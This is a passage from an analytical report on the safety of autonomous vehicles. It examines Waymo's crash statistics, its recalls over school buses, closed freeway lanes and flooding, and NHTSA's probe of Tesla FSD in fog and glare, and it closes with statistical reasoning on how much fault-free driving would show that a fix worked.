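| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark, and about 183 with any injury, compared with 1,024 expected. Chance cannot explain the gap in serious crashes, despite the small count, because even at the upper end of a 95% interval, Waymo's rate would be 85% below the human rate.

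Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and human crashes from police records in the same counties. The human figures leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the other two outcomes for unreported crashes, which probably understates its advantage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) is an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles.

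Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against NHTSA's public list, but the mileage comes only from Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, notes that companies are not required to report their miles and that Waymo's competitors do not do so voluntarily. Without that mileage, nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for those companies.

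The comparison has other limits. The benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars, so Waymo's advantage over a sober person in a new car would be smaller. None of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 across them, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The percentage reduction in any one city therefore depends heavily on the human rate, including any error in it.

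The comparison's main limitation as a measure of performance in unusual conditions is that it counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car. If a robotaxi drives past a school bus while a child is crossing and hits nobody, the trip adds to Waymo's mileage but not to its crash count.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an evaluation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove round a stopped bus, close to students getting off. Since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. By 24 November the school district in Austin had documented 19 such incidents, according to an email from an NHTSA official (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In one, the district wrote, the car passed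 the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

On 10 December Waymo filed a recall, which in US law is a formal notice of a safety defect. The remedy was a software update that required no workshop visit. According to the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

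Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this behaviour. It had already updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told NPR that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Michigan Public, 2025).

Education Week (2026) reports that Austin's count of incidents had reached 23 by late January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry at that time. It is examining incidents on 12 and 14 January, about two months after the update.

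On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The regulator said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replies that it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. It has also declined to keep its cars away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*).

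Neither NHTSA's figure nor Waymo's shows whether the update worked. The cars drove with the faulty release for about two months, from mid-September 2025 until the update was complete, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year later. If there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 21 in the following twelve, most would have come after the update even though the monthly number had fallen by more than 80%. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that NHTSA has not made the total public and that a query is not a finding. Waymo's figure is also weak evidence, because a citation requires someone to record the incident and pursue it, and few school buses run during the summer holidays.

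The update may also have fixed one cause of the violations and left others. Wilson describes a violation that occurred after a remote operator in Michigan misidentified a school bus, so asking a person for help did not guarantee the right answer. Education Week reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, and the August release cannot have caused any that happened before it.

### Closed freeway lanes

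Waymo's freeway problems recurred after each attempt to fix them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first two sets of incidents. On 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

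Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June filed a recall for 3,871 vehicles. In the filing, which NHTSA published, Waymo states that the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, had not recognised the roadworks, or both. The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to get more information about planned closures and to let remote staff do more to help a car that entered one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

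Waymo recorded at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but that three cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November. The next day, another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide.

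Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives a figure of 4,488 vehicles, taken from the recall documents. Some press reports gave 3,871, the number in the June filing. The remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents and described its recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

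Waymo's accounts of April, May and the autumn add up to at least 24 entries into closed roads or lanes. They omit how many closures its cars handled correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate. The crash comparison cannot substitute for that rate, because its human benchmark excludes freeways.

### Hand signals, floods and a power cut

Waymo issued its other November recall because some cars stopped for police officers directing traffic by hand but did not stay stopped. Waymo had already deployed an update for this fault, according to one report cited by The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents.

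A crash in Austin in May 2026 illustrates the difficulty, though it may not be one of the events behind the recall. In Platform Aeronaut's copy of an *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), Waymo describes a car that stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic. The car waited for the cross traffic to clear, moved into the junction and collided with a passenger car at 8 miles per hour. Nobody reported an injury. Waiting for a gap is sensible at a junction with stop signs, but when an officer is directing traffic, a driver has to follow the officer's signals even if there is a gap.

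Waymo issued a recall in May 2026 over how its cars respond to flooded roads. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross.

The power cut that put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a weakness in remote help. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote operator before proceeding. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many cars requested confirmation at once that replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo promised an update that would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

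Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every ten hours, which makes 100 requests an hour, and each reply takes a minute. Five operators can answer 300 requests an hour, three times the usual demand. If a power cut makes every car request help once an hour, 1,000 requests arrive in the first hour and 700 are still waiting at the end of it. A fleet that relies on human operators in unfamiliar scenes therefore needs enough of them to handle events that affect every car at once.

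### Tesla's driver assistance in fog and glare

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas, titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024), after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

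In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, typically the last stage before it closes an investigation or seeks a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis focuses on whether FSD can detect that its view has deteriorated and warn the driver early enough. At 100 kilometres per hour a car travels 28 metres a second, so a warning two seconds before impact leaves the driver 56 metres to look up, understand the problem and brake.

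The case was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla a letter asking for more evidence (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA, 2026). The letter contains 24 requests, due by 12 August, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (*NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*, 2026). One concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". Tesla began removing radar from some models in 2021 and relying on cameras instead. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned the degraded-visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

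Electrek writes that NHTSA found the system fails to warn drivers. Bloomberg's report, carried by Transport Topics, more cautiously describes this as a concern raised by the review of crashes. Bloomberg's description fits this stage of the case better, since the analysis is meant to test how well the warnings work. Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not establish a low crash rate without the number of miles FSD drove in fog, glare and dust. NHTSA is also concerned that Tesla under-reports such crashes, so the true number may be higher.

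### Stated causes and inferred ones

Waymo's system combines learned components with other software. Neither the school-bus filing nor the June construction filing attributes a failure to a learned policy or to a gap in the training data. The table separates what the official documents state from what a reader might infer.

| Problem | Stated in the documents | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | After a change in prediction, the software calculated that the car was blocking a priority vehicle | The car had detected the bus, so the fault lay in the decision to move |
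| Flooded lanes | On faster roads the car may slow without stopping after it detects water | Detection worked better than the choice of action |
| Freeway works, April and May | The software gave other hazards priority, failed to recognise the works, or both | Unfamiliar appearance, an unfamiliar situation or a poor rule could be responsible |
| Tesla in poor visibility | NHTSA is assessing whether FSD detects the problem and warns the driver in time | The cameras may have lacked the information needed to drive safely |

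The school-bus failure is the hardest to call a distribution shift, because what changed between August and September 2025 was Waymo's software, not the buses. If the new prediction method was a learned network, retraining might have improved it on most road users but made it worse around school buses, much as training on new demonstrations can make a policy lose older skills. This is conjecture, since a mistake in hand-written code could have had the same effect.

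The closed lanes look more like the roadworks in Fail2Drive, but the resemblance may be misleading. PlanT 2.0 failed in CARLA when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones, whereas Waymo's cars drove between cones with the cones still in place. More varied images of roadworks might help if the cars failed to recognise the works, but not if they recognised them and gave another hazard priority.

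Fog and glare can remove information from the image as well as change how it looks, so they are not purely appearance shift. A pedestrian at dusk looks different but still produces some signal in the image, which a better encoder might detect. When the sun saturates the camera, that signal may be missing altogether, and aligning features cannot restore it. The correct action also changes, because a driver who cannot see ahead should slow down.

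### How many clean encounters are enough

After each update, the practical question is how many successes would show that the fault has become rare. Suppose a car fails in each encounter with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

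The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 encounters without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure, or about 47,000 encounters if there is a single failure.

Collecting enough encounters with a rare event takes a long time, even with a large fleet. Waymo's total grew from 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 to 271.3 million at the end of June 2026, an average of more than 3 million miles a week. Waymo's filings do not include encounter rates, so the ones used here are invented. If a car met a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, a fleet driving 3 million miles a week would have 300 encounters a week and would need 100 weeks to reach 30,000. If a car met a closed freeway lane once every 100,000 miles, reaching 30,000 encounters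 would take 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years.

The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent. On 18 May, seven cars with the same software entered closed lanes in one region, which may amount to one or two failures repeated rather than seven separate ones. Clean encounters can also be repetitive. Suppose 30,000 of them consist of 100 passes at each of 300 construction sites, and the software handles each site either correctly every time or wrongly every time. Then *n* is 300, and the upper limit is 1% of sites. The 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed in one day are also weaker evidence than 7,000 crossings spread over many power cuts.

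A software change can make earlier evidence of safety less relevant. The features that keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses existed before August 2025, but Waymo states that they caused this behaviour only after the new release. Clean encounters with the old version were therefore weak evidence about the new one. If Waymo replaced its software every six weeks, the imagined fleet would meet 1,800 school buses with each version. Even without a failure, those encounters would show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 600.

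Restarting the count of clean encounters from zero is too strict when most of the software stays the same. Waymo can also test a new version on recorded encounters, and it says it checks every release against a safety framework before the cars use it. Simulated encounters are much faster to collect, but they count as much as real ones only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes the failure on the road. The number of encounters needed also depends on the required standard. If human drivers illegally passed one stopped school bus in 100, 300 independent clean encounters would be enough to show that Waymo did better. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people commit this offence before it decided on the 2025 recall, but the filing contains no figure.

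According to Wilson, Waymo argues that recall procedures designed for physical repairs do not suit software that improves continuously. An update can correct a fault in every car within days, whereas human drivers do not automatically learn from each other's mistakes. But an update can also introduce a new fault across the whole fleet, as the August release did.
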